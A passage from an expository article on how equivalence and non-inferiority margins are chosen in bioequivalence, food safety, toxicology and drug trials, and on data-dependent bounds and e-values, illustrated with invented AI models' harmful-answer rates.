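ln(0.80) = −0.223 and ln(1.25) = +0.223

Under an older range of 80% to 120%, A would have been at the limit when compared with B, but B would have been outside it when compared with A, so the verdict depended on which product the company called the reference. Logarithms also suit the data because differences in absorption tend to multiply rather than add.

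The whole interval must fit within the limits, so in practice a generic can't deliver 25% more of the drug than the original, although people often read the rule that way. If the study is precise to within a factor of 1.1, a generic with an observed ratio of 115% has an interval from about 105% to 127%, and fails because the upper end is above 125%.

Regulators became interested in bioequivalence because patients were harmed. The review *Bioequivalence* begins its history in the early 1970s with reports of poisoning by digoxin, a heart drug. Around then, a British company changed its manufacturing process and accidentally increased how much digoxin patients absorbed from its tablets. *History lessons*, a post on a forum for bioequivalence specialists, traces the FDA's first 20% rule to a workshop in December 1971. That rule was the power approach that Schuirmann later criticized. The rival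 75/75 rule, from 1978, required at least 75% of the volunteers to have individual ratios between 75% and 125%. The FDA recommended the current test in 1992.

The reason for choosing 20% is much harder to find. Another post on the forum, *Confidence Interval*, has an anecdote in which somebody asks what difference people would find acceptable, and the 20% comes from their answer. The post also describes a survey about the switch to logarithms, held at a conference in Toronto in 1989. A third of the participants wanted never to use logarithms, a third wanted always to use them, and a third wanted to let the data decide. Bonate (1998), in *Bioequivalence question*, asked a mailing list of pharmacologists whether anyone knew the scientific basis of the 80/125 rule. Someone at the FDA replied the same day by quoting the 1992 guidance.

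The FDA says in a footnote to its draft *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2022) that the usual bioequivalence range generally rests on a clinical judgement that products outside it should be denied market access. It does not claim that the range was derived. The convention therefore began as a judgement about consequences, but it covers a very wide variety of drugs and can't suit them all equally well. Some drugs have a narrow therapeutic index, meaning that a small change in dose can make treatment fail or cause serious side effects. *Evaluation of a Proposed Approach for the Determination of the Bioequivalence Acceptance* describes how regulators are usually stricter with these drugs. European regulators commonly narrow the range to about 90% to 111%.

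A convention exists before anyone runs the study, so a company can't choose limits that suit its own product, and competitors face the same limits. But the 80% to 125% range rests on a clinical judgement that doesn't carry over to other fields. Researchers who use the range elsewhere would need a new reason why a 25% increase in, say, a rate of serious harm is small.

### As much variation as people already accept

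The amount of some drugs that a person absorbs varies so much from dose to dose that a small study could easily fail to show that the original product is equivalent to itself. The FDA's *Statistical Approaches to Establishing Bioequivalence* (2001) discusses criteria that allow for this by accepting a generic if its difference from the original is not substantially greater than the difference between two doses of the original. The limits are therefore wider when the original is more variable.

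The FDA now applies a version of this idea to drugs whose variation within one person reaches about 30%. *Comparative Bioequivalence and Safety Evaluation of Ibuprofen/Phenylephrine Hydrochloride Fixed‐Dose Combination Tablets* used it because people absorb phenylephrine very unevenly. At the 30% threshold, the implied limits jump from 80–125% to about 77–130%, and at 50% variation they are about 66–152%. As a safeguard, the observed ratio must still lie between 80% and 125%.

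European regulators make a similar argument for genetically modified crops. A typical assessment covers dozens of characteristics, such as nutrient levels, and for most of them nobody has said how large a difference would matter. EFSA therefore estimates equivalence limits from commercial varieties with a history of safe use. Van der Voet and colleagues set out the method in 2011, in the paper that objected to the phrase "proof of hazard". EFSA asks the company to grow the modified crop alongside its closest conventional counterpart and commercial varieties, with at least six of these varieties in total across all the sites. A statistical model separates the variation between varieties from the variation between sites and plots. The limits cover the range around the average commercial variety where about 95% of such varieties should fall. The analyst then compares the modified crop with that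 average and classifies it as equivalent, not equivalent, or in one of two less certain classes in between.

These limits have a better justification than a purely statistical rule would. People have eaten varieties from across the range for years, so a modified crop with a vitamin level inside it gives little new reason for concern about that vitamin. The argument works only if there is good reason to think that the commercial varieties are safe and if their differences are real. The limits widen in proportion to the variation between varieties, so a company that includes an unusual variety makes its own crop more likely to pass. If the varieties hardly differ, the model can estimate the variation between them as zero, and EFSA then has no limits to test against.

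The FDA tried a simpler rule for biosimilars, which are close copies of drugs made in living cells. In a 2017 draft guidance, *Statistical Approaches to Evaluate Analytical Similarity*, it proposed an equivalence test for the most critical laboratory measurements, with a margin of 1.5 times the standard deviation between batches of the original drug. A company copying a drug that varied more between batches would therefore get a wider margin, regardless of how differences from the original affected patients.

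The multiplier also happens to suit the number of batches a company might realistically test. With ten batches of each product, two products with the same true average pass about nine times in ten with a margin of 1.5 standard deviations, but only about four times in ten with a margin of 1 standard deviation. This makes 1.5 workable, but it isn't a medical reason to prefer it.

The FDA withdrew the draft in June 2018. It cited comments about the statistical methods and the number of batches of the original drug that companies would have to sample, which could make biosimilars slower and more expensive to develop. A new draft in 2019 still used variability as a standard. It recommended quality ranges, where most batches of the biosimilar have to fall within a certain number of standard deviations of the original drug's average.

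Such ranges are unreliable when a company has few batches. *Analytical Characterization, Pharmacokinetics, Safety, and Preliminary Immunogenicity of GNR-062* describes a candidate copy of an enzyme used to treat Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. For physical and chemical properties, the researchers accept values within 3 standard deviations of the original's average, which they take to cover 99.7% of batches. But they had only four batches of each product, and a range estimated from so few would on average include only about 93% of further batches of the original, even if its manufacturing never changed. Another four batches could easily have given a range half or twice as wide. The researchers acknowledge that four batches leave both the average and the standard deviation uncertain, and they also report the results for individual batches.

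### Standard effect sizes and the benchmark response

When nobody knows how much a difference matters, researchers often measure it in standard deviations between individuals and compare it with a rule of thumb, such as the popular threshold of half a standard deviation. This threshold owes much of its popularity to *Interpretation of changes in health-related quality of life* (2003), in which Norman, Sloan and Wyrwich reviewed 38 studies and found that the smallest important change averaged very close to this threshold.

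The half-standard-deviation regularity concerns questionnaires about quality of life, and it is a poor reason to set a margin of that size elsewhere. It also describes a change that matters to patients, so by the European agency's reasoning the margin should be smaller. Like any limit based on variability, a margin of half a standard deviation widens with the spread of the data. In a more mixed group of patients, it allows a larger loss for each of them.

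Kelter (2021), in *Bayesian Hodges-Lehmann tests for statistical equivalence in the two-sample setting*, observes that the choice of equivalence limits often seems arbitrary. Kelter proposes choosing them for their error rates and power instead, using simulations to show how a wider or narrower range would perform at each sample size. These calculations help researchers plan a study by showing what it can establish, but they don't show which differences are harmless. A difference that the study is too small to rule out could still be harmful.

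Toxicology's nearest thing to an agreed effect size is the benchmark response. Toxicologists pick a small change in an effect, fit a curve to the results of an animal study, and find the dose that would cause that change, called the benchmark dose. For effects that an animal either has or doesn't have, such as a tumor, the usual benchmark response is an extra risk of 10%. With P(0) as the share of untreated animals affected and P(d) as the share affected at dose *d*, the extra risk is

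(P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

If 3% of untreated animals develop the tumor, the benchmark dose is the one at which 12.7% do. For continuous measurements such as organ weight, EFSA's 2017 guidance used a 5% change in the average by default. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2012 guidance recommends a change in the average of one standard deviation of the control group if nobody has established what change is biologically significant. If 1% of untreated animals have abnormally high values, an increase of that size raises the share to about 9%.

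Regulators chose these numbers for a purpose other than setting equivalence margins. An extra risk of 10% is near the smallest that an ordinary animal study can detect, and no regulator considers it an acceptable risk of cancer for people. The benchmark dose is only a starting point. For most effects other than cancer, regulators divide its lower confidence limit by safety factors, often 100 in total, to get an exposure they consider safe. If two laboratories use the benchmark response as a margin, people who rely on the verdict have no comparable protection.

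The organizers could still use benchmark doses to compare the seven Ames laboratories in the previous section, by finding the dose at which each laboratory observes the same agreed rise in revertants. A ratio of doses is easier to interpret than a difference in transformed counts. But the organizers would still have to decide whether a twofold or threefold difference between laboratories is tolerable, because the benchmark response doesn't determine that.

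### Five margins for the same two models

The invented AI models from the first section show how much the choice of source matters. The reference model gives harmful help on 3.0% of harmful prompts. The starting points in the table are invented too.

| Source of the margin | Starting point | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The developer expects a million harmful requests a year, and the people consulted would accept at most 5,000 extra harmful answers | 0.5 |
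| Convention | The failure rate may rise to 125% of the reference rate | 0.75 |
| Variability | Five earlier models failed on 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 6% of prompts, and the margin is 1.5 standard deviations | 2.3 |
| Standard effect size | Half the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail answer | 8.5 |
| Retained share | Without safety training the model fails on 60% of prompts, and the new model must preserve 60% of the improvement | 22.8 |

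The 90% interval for the difference between the two models ran from −0.8 to +1.8 points, so the new model would pass with the last three margins and fail with the first two. With the largest margin, a model that gave harmful help on a quarter of the prompts could count as equivalent, because the margin is 40% of the effect of safety training, and that effect was large. The margin based on the standard effect size would let the failure rate almost quadruple.

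A developer could defend any of the five margins in a sentence or two, but only the first comes with a reason why the difference would be tolerable. The third could have one too, if there were independent grounds to consider all five earlier models safe, including the one that failed on 6% of prompts. The developer's decision to release them is not enough.

The first margin also needs the most prompts to test. The developer's test was already too small for a margin of 1 point, let alone half a point. For drug trials, the European Medicines Agency considers it "not good practice to define an arbitrary achievable margin", and the developer would be doing this if it chose a margin because 1,000 prompts could support it. If a trial of feasible size can't rule out a difference that matters, the company should acknowledge that it can't demonstrate the claim at the expected standard. The agency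 also strongly discourages companies from setting or changing a margin once the trial is over.

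## What goes wrong when the margin is chosen after the results?

The European Medicines Agency objects to margins chosen after the results because a company can hardly prove that the results did not influence its choice. Statisticians have also warned of "potential biases" and of tests that "may not be interpretable". Campbell and Gustafson collected several of these warnings but thought it was still unclear exactly what goes wrong, so they tried to work it out.

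### A test that nobody can fail

They start with an extreme case, which they call pathological. Some researchers measure a difference and get a 90% confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.5. They have no margin, so they take the end of the interval that lies further from zero, add a tiny amount, and announce that any difference below 0.51 is negligible. With L and U for the two ends of the interval and ε for the tiny amount, the rule is

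Δ = max(|L|, |U|) + ε

The interval lies inside ±0.51, so the researchers declare equivalence. They would have done so with any data, because they set the margin just wide enough to contain the interval. If the interval had run from −3 to 8, the margin would have been a little over 8. Passing this test is therefore uninformative, unlike passing an ordinary equivalence test, which two things that differ by the margin or more will fail at least 95% of the time.

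Most people who choose a margin late don't go to that extreme, so Campbell and Gustafson also simulated the cases in between. In the appendix to their preprint, they describe drawing two groups of 50 values whose true averages differ by 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. In each run, they chose at random between two ways of setting the margin. One was to use a number just below 0.5, whatever the data showed, so the true difference was always slightly too large and any finding of equivalence was wrong. The other was to fit the margin to the interval, as in the extreme case. They varied the probability of fitting the margin from 0 to 100%, with 50,000 runs at each setting.

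Among runs where the true difference is at least as large as the margin, the error rate is the share that end in a finding of equivalence. The rate stays at the nominal 5% when the margin is independent of the data. It rises as the margin becomes more correlated with the data, and reaches 100% when the margin depends entirely on the data. Campbell and Gustafson call this a pseudo-type I error, because a proper hypothesis is a fixed statement about the world, and the hypothesis here changes with each data set.

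On that definition, the error rate rises slowly at first. The set-up implies a rate of about 9% if researchers fit the margin to the data half of the time, and about 34% if they do so nine times in ten. If they always fit the margin, the rate is 100%, but most of their claims are still true, because the true difference exceeds the margin in only about one run in 20. The formal defence of data-dependent margins in the next section builds on this.

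Choosing the margin after the results also has the same effect as choosing the significance level after the results. For any one set of data, each margin has a significance level at which the test would just pass. The two invented AI models gave harmful help on 3.0% and 3.5% of prompts. With a margin of 2 points, they pass at a level of about 3%. With a margin of 1 point, they would pass only if the developer accepted a 26% risk of wrongly declaring equivalence. Nobody would let a developer choose a 26% level after seeing the results, but widening the margin from 1 point to 2 at that stage produces the same verdict and looks much more respectable.

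### What independence requires

Campbell and Gustafson conclude that an equivalence test is valid if the margin is completely independent of the data, no matter when somebody sets it. This differs slightly from the usual advice to set the margin first. Setting it in advance is one way to keep it independent, since nobody can fit a margin to results that do not exist yet. But someone who has not seen the results could also set it after the study ends, or the field may already have a standard margin.

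A margin set in advance can still depend on the data. Suppose a developer runs the 1,000 prompts on a nearly finished model, looks at the scores, and then writes down a margin for the official test of the final version. The margin would predate the official test, but the developer could still have based it on the earlier scores.

Suppose an analyst sees that the two models' upper limit is 1.8 and then proposes a margin of 2 points. That margin is independent of the results if the analyst would still have proposed 2, and accepted that the new model failed, had the limit been 2.3. If the analyst would have proposed 2.5 instead, the margin came from the results. Nobody can observe what the analyst would have done, and the analyst may not know either. The EMEA noted in 2000 that researchers can often find plausible arguments for a retrospective choice, and that there is room for bias "however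 well intentioned the researcher may be".

The harm depends on the widest margin the analyst would have accepted. Suppose the largest tolerable difference is 2 percentage points, and the new model is exactly that much worse, with a true failure rate of 5% against 3% for the old one. After seeing the results, the analyst picks the smallest whole-number margin that they satisfy, up to the widest the analyst would accept.

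| Largest margin the analyst would defend | Chance of announcing equivalence |
|---|---|
| 2 points | about 5% |
| 3 points | about 30% |
| 4 points | about 70% |
| Any margin | 100% |

Even an analyst who would raise the margin no higher than 3 points after seeing the results has about six times the intended error rate. Readers could protect themselves by looking at the margin instead of the verdict, but not if the developer writes only that the two models are comparably safe.

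### Narrowing and widening

European regulators long treated narrowing a margin after the results as harmless, although the narrowed margin also depends on the data. The EMEA gave the example of a bioequivalence study with the conventional limits of 0.80 to 1.25 for the ratio between two products. If the study's 90% interval ran from 0.90 to 1.15, the company could conclude that the true ratio lay in that narrower range, and the study would still be satisfactory if regulators later tightened the requirement to 15%. But if the interval ran from 0.75 to 1.20, the company could not make the study pass by widening its limits to 25%, because everybody would conclude that it had chosen them to fit the results.

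Narrowing the margin after seeing the results is safe in one respect, because the chance of a false claim stays at or below 5%. The claims are nested, so equivalence within a smaller margin implies equivalence within any larger one. Suppose a developer tests whether two models are equivalent at margins of 3, 2 and 1 points and reports the smallest margin that passes. If the true difference is 1.5 points, only the claim at 1 point is false, and the test at that margin wrongly passes at most 5% of the time. The same limit holds however many margins the developer adds.

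The same protection applies to the statement that a ratio lies between 0.75 and 1.25. As a description of the data, the interval from 0.75 to 1.20 is as trustworthy as the one from 0.90 to 1.15. But the company's own protocol had ruled out calling a product equivalent if it might deliver less than 80% as much of the drug as the reference product. If the company widened the limits, it would discard its only judgement about how close the products must be to count as equivalent.

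Researchers can answer critics by narrowing the margin after the results. Campbell and Gustafson quote a 2016 trial of two anesthetics in heart surgery by Jones and colleagues, who admitted that their margin might seem overly generous. Jones's team added that their conclusions would have been the same with a margin as low as 1.5%. A reader who dislikes the original margin can then judge the smaller one.

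However, if researchers may always narrow the margin after seeing the results but never widen it, the prudent strategy is to write down the largest margin they can get away with and shrink it later. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this might look opportunistic. Ng (2003) also objects to testing many nested margins, in *Issues of simultaneous tests for noninferiority and superiority*. He accepts that it does not raise the type I error, but compares it to choosing the hypothesis after the results and worries about what happens when somebody repeats the study.

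Suppose the developer reports the narrowest margin that the two models satisfy, which is just above 1.8 points. A colleague then repeats the test with 1,000 new prompts per model. The repeat confirms the claim only if its upper limit is no higher than the first test's. The two tests have the same design, so before anyone runs them, each is equally likely to produce the smaller upper limit. The chance of confirming the claim is therefore only about 50%.

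Any result that barely passes has this weakness. If the true difference between the models were the observed half a point, a repeat would show equivalence to within 2 points only about 53% of the time, even if the developer had fixed the 2-point margin a year earlier. Reporting the narrowest margin the result meets makes every result borderline, including those that would have met the original margin comfortably. A developer can avoid this by claiming equivalence at the original margin and reporting the interval next to it.

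Ng recommended that a company use its own preliminary assessment to choose between a test of non-inferiority and a test of superiority, which checks whether the new treatment is better. Koyama and Westfall replied by weighing the consequences of the possible mistakes. They found that running both tests generally leads to smaller losses, except when the two treatments are very likely to be equivalent. That exception is large, because people who set out to show that two things are alike usually have good reason to think they are.

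The 2025 draft from the European Medicines Agency is stricter about narrowing than the EMEA was. Under the draft, companies should typically draw conclusions from the margin they specified in advance, not from the observed interval. The agency's reason is that narrowing the margin afterwards can raise the risk of a false claim. A trial often has secondary outcomes as well as a main one, and a company usually tests them in a fixed order to keep the overall risk at 2.5%. If it passes at the planned margin and then tests both a narrower margin and a secondary outcome at the full 2.5%, either test can produce a false claim, so the overall risk can approach 5%. A company can still claim a narrower margin if it includes that margin in the testing plan beforehand. Claiming superiority also counts as narrowing, since it shrinks the margin to zero.

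The old advice still seems right for a trial with a single outcome. An AI developer comparing two models on ten hazard categories has more reason to follow the new advice, because the developer could otherwise quote a narrow margin for whichever categories happened to come out well. The EMA's web page for *Switching between superiority and non-inferiority* (2000) already describes that document as superseded, although its replacement is still a draft.

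### Two margins that were early and too wide

Ximelagatran was a pill meant to replace warfarin, which prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat but requires regular blood tests. Its manufacturer, AstraZeneca, compared the two drugs in two large trials, SPORTIF III and SPORTIF V. The margin, set in advance, was 2 percentage points in the yearly rate of strokes and related blood clots. Ximelagatran met it in both trials, and some doctors called the results a major breakthrough.

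The FDA, however, called the margin too liberal in its documents, according to The Pharma Letter's *FDA panel document notes concerns on Exanta safety and efficacy* (2004), which refers to the drug by its brand name. The agency said that the drug could be only half as effective as warfarin and still count as non-inferior. The consumer group Public Citizen told the agency that the margin made both trials seriously flawed.

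The SPORTIF III results support the complaint about the margin, but not the suspicion about the drug. arznei-telegramm (2004), a German drug bulletin, gives yearly rates of strokes and clots of 1.6% with ximelagatran and 2.3% with warfarin. A margin of 2 percentage points would therefore have allowed a rate of 4.3% with ximelagatran, almost twice the warfarin rate. But the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.4 to +0.1 points, so the drug would have passed in this trial even with a margin of 0.25 points. In *Trials and Tribulations of Noninferiority* (2006), the trial's investigators made a related complaint, that a critical analysis had neglected SPORTIF III and the pooled results. Critics have a reason to trust SPORTIF III less than SPORTIF V, which was double-blind, because patients and doctors in SPORTIF III knew who was taking which drug.

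The drug also failed because of concerns about liver safety, which may have mattered more than the margin. BioCentury's *Exanta strikes out* (2004) reports that the FDA's advisory panel voted 11 to 1 that the company had not shown a favorable balance of risks and benefits for stroke prevention, though Campbell and Gustafson call the decision unanimous. Healio (2004), a medical news outlet, says that the panel rejected the drug over safety. The FDA documents mentioned two deaths from liver failure despite intense monitoring. In October the agency found the drug not approvable, and Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *AstraZeneca Exanta "not approvable"* (2004) names liver safety as a key concern.

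The EVEREST II trial compared surgery for a leaking heart valve with a clip that doctors insert through a catheter. The researchers counted the patients who, after 12 months, were alive, had not needed surgery for a malfunctioning valve, and had no serious leak. The clip met its non-inferiority margin, and the researchers claimed success. The FDA replied that "non-inferiority is not implied due to the large margin", and that the data were inadequate to support approval as an alternative to standard surgery.

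The agency did approve the clip in October 2013, but for different patients. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) limits it to people whose doctors consider valve surgery prohibitively risky. Surgery is not a realistic alternative for them, so it matters much less whether the clip is nearly as good.

Both margins were independent of the data, so the tests had their intended error rates. But they tested whether the new treatment was worse by an amount that was already unacceptable, which did not interest regulators. The 2025 European draft says that meeting a margin fixed in advance does not automatically lead to a positive decision, and these cases show why a regulator would want to keep that freedom.

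Companies can also fairly complain about the critics' timing. In both cases, as Campbell and Gustafson describe them, regulators judged the margin too generous only after the data were available. Once a result is known, people can always find a margin that gives the verdict they want. The complaint is weaker if the critic explains what the margin would permit, as the FDA did when it said that ximelagatran might be half as effective as warfarin.

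### Margins that came late and were accepted

In one 12-week study, MannKind, the maker of the inhaled insulin Afrezza, wanted to show that Afrezza with metformin, a common diabetes drug, was better than metformin with a secretagogue, a drug that makes the pancreas release more insulin. The outcome was the change in HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months. Afrezza did not prove superior, and the company had not specified a non-inferiority margin.

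An FDA statistician nevertheless noted that Afrezza was non-inferior by the standard margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points of HbA1c, because the upper end of the 95% interval was 0.3. The statistician chose this margin after seeing the result, but it was already a standard and MannKind had not picked it. Campbell and Gustafson use the case to show that a margin can be independent even if the researchers didn't specify it. The case is also close to the exception that the EMEA allowed in 2000 for rare cases with a widely accepted margin.

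The standard may not have been the right one to borrow, because it was for insulins and the comparison was with a different kind of drug. With a margin of 0.3, the result would have been borderline. The decision to look at non-inferiority also came after the test of superiority had failed, and the 2025 draft calls this kind of switch rarely acceptable. Besides the missing margin, the draft mentions problems such as patients not taking their medicine. This can make two treatments look more alike than they are, and using a standard margin doesn't correct for it.

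In another case that Campbell and Gustafson describe, the FDA had to calculate the margin itself. The ALLY-3 trial of the hepatitis C drug daclatasvir had no control group, because every patient received the drug with sofosbuvir. The agency used earlier trials to estimate how well patients did on an older combination, sofosbuvir with ribavirin, and derived a margin from historical data. It concluded that the new combination was non-inferior. Its reviewers gave clinical reasons for the margin, but they had to choose and interpret the historical data for this one drug. That makes it harder to be sure the margin is independent than if they had used one that everyone already uses.

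Researchers sometimes choose a margin after seeing their own results. Chang and colleagues (2008) compared three and five days of steroid tablets for children with asthma attacks, found no significant difference, and wrote that it would have been ideal to define a margin in advance. They then used 0.20 on a symptom score as the margin, which they had chosen as the smallest important difference, and concluded that the two courses were equally effective. If they chose that number when they planned the trial, the results probably didn't influence it. But it may have been too large, because a margin should normally be smaller than any difference that matters to patients.

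### A reason for the number

These cases differ because timing and justification are separate requirements. Fixing a margin early protects the error rate, but it gives no reason to think that differences below the margin are harmless. Campbell and Gustafson acknowledge this. They also propose that psychology journals consider default margins in standard deviations, and mention 0.2, a conventional "small" effect, for outcomes in units that are hard to interpret. A journal could publish such a default years before any study, so it would be independent of the results. For the two AI models, however, a margin of 0.2 standard deviations would be about 3.4 points, so the failure rate could more than double and still be within the margin.

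A margin chosen after the results can still be well justified. In the previous section, a limit of 5,000 extra harmful answers a year led to a margin of half a point. That argument would be just as good if someone made it after seeing the interval. The models fail with that margin, so nobody would suspect the developer of choosing it to pass, though people might suspect a competitor of choosing it to make them fail.

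Campbell and Gustafson recommend that researchers who chose their margin only after the results admit the potential for bias and justify the margin entirely by facts outside the data. They would prefer that researchers never set their own margins, even in advance, because researchers have an incentive to publish. Under a publication policy they proposed in 2018, a journal's editors and reviewers examine the margin before the study begins. AI developers have at least as strong an incentive. A later section considers who could set margins for them.

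An independent party would not end the disagreement over the margin. In a trial comparing the eye drug Avastin with the far more expensive Lucentis, some people thought the margin of five letters on an eye chart was generous even before the results came out. By then, many doctors had decided that Avastin was good enough and were prescribing it widely.

Researchers with no margin can also report just the confidence interval. The developer would write that the new model's failure rate is plausibly between 0.8 points lower and 1.8 points higher than the old one's, and leave out the word "equivalent". Campbell and Gustafson think readers may consider an effect unlikely if such an interval includes zero and is "narrow enough". But to decide whether an interval 2.6 points wide is narrow enough, readers still need to know how large a difference would matter.

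## Can the data supply the margin instead?

When a developer reports only the confidence interval, its upper end already looks like a margin to readers. For the two AI models, that is 1.8 points. Statisticians have suggested such reports on and off for fifty years, usually as a supplement to an equivalence test. In March 2026, two statisticians argued that such a report should replace the test wherever no natural margin exists.

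The 1.8 points are a data-dependent margin, a bound on the true difference, computed from the data by a rule fixed in advance. The margin is the result here, whereas in the test that Campbell and Gustafson called pathological, almost the same number was the standard that the results had to meet.

### Fifty years of bounds

In 1976 Westlake, a statistician working on drug formulations, proposed confidence intervals centred on zero. An ordinary interval is centred on the observed difference, so one end usually lies further from zero, and that end decides whether two things count as alike. *B-Value and Empirical Equivalence Bound* (Zhao, Caffo and Ewen, 2022) explains that centring the interval on zero brings that end closer to zero. For the two models, the ordinary 95% interval runs from −1.05 to +2.05 points, while Westlake's runs from about −1.8 to +1.8.

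Fixed margins became standard instead of margins drawn from the data. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, trace how this happened. Dunnett and Gent in 1977 and Blackwelder in 1982 wanted a more formal method and recast the problem as a test of one fixed margin. International guidelines for clinical trials adopted that approach in 1998 and 2000, and a large literature on how to justify the margin followed.

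In 1986 Hauck and Anderson tried to avoid choosing a confidence level by plotting the bound for every level. For the two models, their curve would pass through 1.2 points at 80% confidence, 1.5 at 90%, 1.8 at 95% and 2.3 at 99%. In 2007 Meyners recommended reporting the least equivalent allowable difference, the smallest margin at which two things would pass an equivalence test. Campbell and Gustafson cite Meyners's view that this number describes the data and is not a test, and that it is sometimes more important to report than a confidence interval. According to Koobs and Koning, all these statisticians saw the bound as an informal aid and did not want it to replace the test.

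Zhao and colleagues call the same quantity the B-value and compare it to a p-value. Readers can apply their own margin to a B-value of 1.8, just as they can apply their own significance level to p = 0.03. Zhao and colleagues recommend the B-value when nobody has a well-justified margin, or when readers may want to apply a different one.

Their next step is harder to defend. After a non-significant difference test, they compute an "empirical equivalence bound", the margin at which two truly identical things would pass an equivalence test with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and then use it as the margin in that test. But the bound is a multiple of the standard error, so a less precise study gets a wider margin. For the two models, the bound would be about 2.6 points with 1,000 prompts per model and about 5.9 with 200. In large samples, two things pass this test whenever the observed difference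 is below about 1.66 standard errors, which is almost exactly the p > 0.10 rule that toxicologists used for the seven laboratories.

### One test for every margin

Koobs and Koning, at Erasmus University Rotterdam, keep the bound and drop the verdict. In the one-sided case, where only a worse result matters, the method has four steps:

1. Choose the level α before seeing the data, for example 5%.
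2. For every possible margin, test whether the true difference could be at least that large.
3. Find the point where the tests start to pass. Larger margins are easier to pass, so there is only one such point.
4. Report that point as the bound, Δ̂.

Statisticians call this inverting a family of tests. For the two models, the test at margin Δ passes when (Δ − 0.5)/0.79 exceeds 1.645, so the bound is

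Δ̂ = 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.79 ≈ 1.8 points.

With θ for the true difference, the guarantee is

Pr(θ < Δ̂) ≥ 1 − α.

The endless series of tests needs no correction because the claims are nested, as they also are when someone narrows a margin after seeing the results. This is also why the analyst in the earlier simulation who always fitted the margin to the data was wrong in only about one run in 20.

A careless developer gains nothing from a small test, because fewer prompts give a larger bound. With the same failure rates, the bound would be 3.4 points with 200 prompts per model and 0.9 points with 10,000.

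Toxicologists who have no threshold can also use the bound to make something close to a claim of global similarity. If they compute a 95% bound for each of seven laboratories and report the largest, they can be 95% confident that no laboratory deviates by more than that. As with the intersection-union rule, this requires no correction for multiple comparisons. They would need a correction to make separate claims about named laboratories, because if the seven bounds were independent, the chance that at least one was too low would be about 30%.

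### A limit on the loss

Koobs and Koning defend the bound by asking how a decision-maker can use it. Their example is a regulator who recommends how much of a food people should eat each day, when the food contains an unknown concentration of a harmful substance. Whatever the regulator recommends, a higher concentration means more harm.

Write L(θ, *d*) for the loss from decision *d* when the true difference is θ, and suppose that for every decision the loss never falls as θ grows. Then

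Pr( L(θ, *d*) ≤ L(Δ̂, *d*) ) ≥ 1 − α.

The decision maker can calculate the loss as if the true difference were equal to the bound, and the actual loss will exceed that figure at most 5% of the time. This is because the loss can exceed the figure only if the true difference, θ, is larger than the bound, Δ̂, and the guarantee limits how often that happens. The argument doesn't depend on which decision is made, so it covers all decisions at once, including one thought of after seeing the data. Earlier work by Andrews and Chen covered only the decision with the smallest guaranteed loss, which people may reject for other reasons.

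Suppose the developer expects a million harmful requests a year, as in the earlier example. Each percentage point is then worth 10,000 extra harmful answers, and the bound translates as follows:

| Decision | Extra harmful answers a year, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Release to everyone | at most 18,000 |
| Release with a filter that stops half of harmful answers | at most 9,000 |
| Release to users who send a quarter of the harmful requests | at most 4,500 |

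(This assumes that the filter works equally well on both models and that the new model fails equally often for all users.) The people consulted in that example would accept 5,000 extra harmful answers, which corresponds to a margin of half a point. An equivalence test at that margin gives only "not shown", but the bound gives the developer a reason to start with a limited release.

A test of a single margin is all the decision maker needs if the loss depends only on whether the difference is above or below some value. An example would be a contract that imposes a fixed penalty once the failure rate has risen by 2 points. Koobs and Koning think such cases are rare. If losses often jumped at a particular value, they argue, people would not struggle so much to choose a margin.

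That evidence is fairly weak. People may struggle because they disagree about who should bear a harm, or because they don't know where the jump is. But the conclusion seems right for harmful answers anyway, since nothing special happens between the 5,000th and the 5,001st.

### Why the confidence level has to come first

Hauck and Anderson's curve lets readers compare bounds at different confidence levels and pick the one they prefer. A developer who dislikes a bound of 1.8 points at 95% confidence can choose 1.5 points at 90% or 1.2 at 80% instead. But the guarantee for each bound holds only if the developer chose its confidence level before seeing the results.

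Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, gives an example with significance levels that also applies to bounds. Suppose the new model is exactly 2 points worse, and the developer wants to publish a bound below 2. The developer reports the 99% bound if it is below 2 and the 95% bound otherwise. Overall, the developer is still wrong only 5% of the time. But every report labelled 99% is wrong, because the developer uses that label only when the 99% bound is below the true difference. The error rate of those reports is 100%, which is 100 times the stated 1%.

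The reports labelled 95% are wrong about 4% of the time, slightly less often than stated. Koning averages the ratio of real to stated error over both kinds of report:

0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.81 ≈ 1.8

A valid procedure would give an average ratio of at most 1. If the developer could pick any level and always picked the one that put the bound just under 2 points, every report would be wrong and the average would be infinite.

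Hemerik and Koning (2024) argue in *Choosing alpha post hoc* that ordinary tests work in practice because nearly everyone in a field uses the same level, which makes it independent of the data. They worry that proposals to lower the standard from 5% to 0.5% might lead some journals to adopt the new level while others keep the old one. A researcher who chose between the two after seeing the p-value would have an average ratio of 1.9. By the same formula, an AI developer who chose afterwards between drug regulators' two levels, 5% and 2.5%, would have an average ratio of 1.5.

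### Evidence that survives browsing

Koobs and Koning fix the curve with e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, computed from the data, that measures the evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the e-value's average over many repetitions is at most 1.

An e-value is like the payout on a one-dollar bet against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the average payout is at most one dollar. A payout of 20 dollars is good evidence that the hypothesis is false, because if the hypothesis were true, this could happen at most one time in 20. Otherwise the average payout would exceed one dollar. An ordinary test at the 5% level is a crude e-value that pays 20 dollars if the test rejects the hypothesis and nothing otherwise.

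A common e-value is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two explanations fit the data. For the two AI models, one explanation can be that the failure rates are equal, and the other that the new model is worse by Δ. With *d* for the observed difference, and treating the standard error as known, the e-value is

e(Δ) = exp( (Δ² − 2*d*Δ) / (2 × SE²) ).

The result is about 4.9 against a difference of 2 points or more, and about 118 against a difference of 3 points or more. The new bound at level α is the smallest Δ at which the e-value reaches 1/α:

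Δ̂ = *d* + √( *d*² + 2 × SE² × ln(1/α) )

| Level α | Ordinary bound, in points | Bound from e-values, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 2.3 | 3.0 |

The developer may browse the right-hand column and choose a row afterwards. The guarantee is that, however the choice depends on the data,

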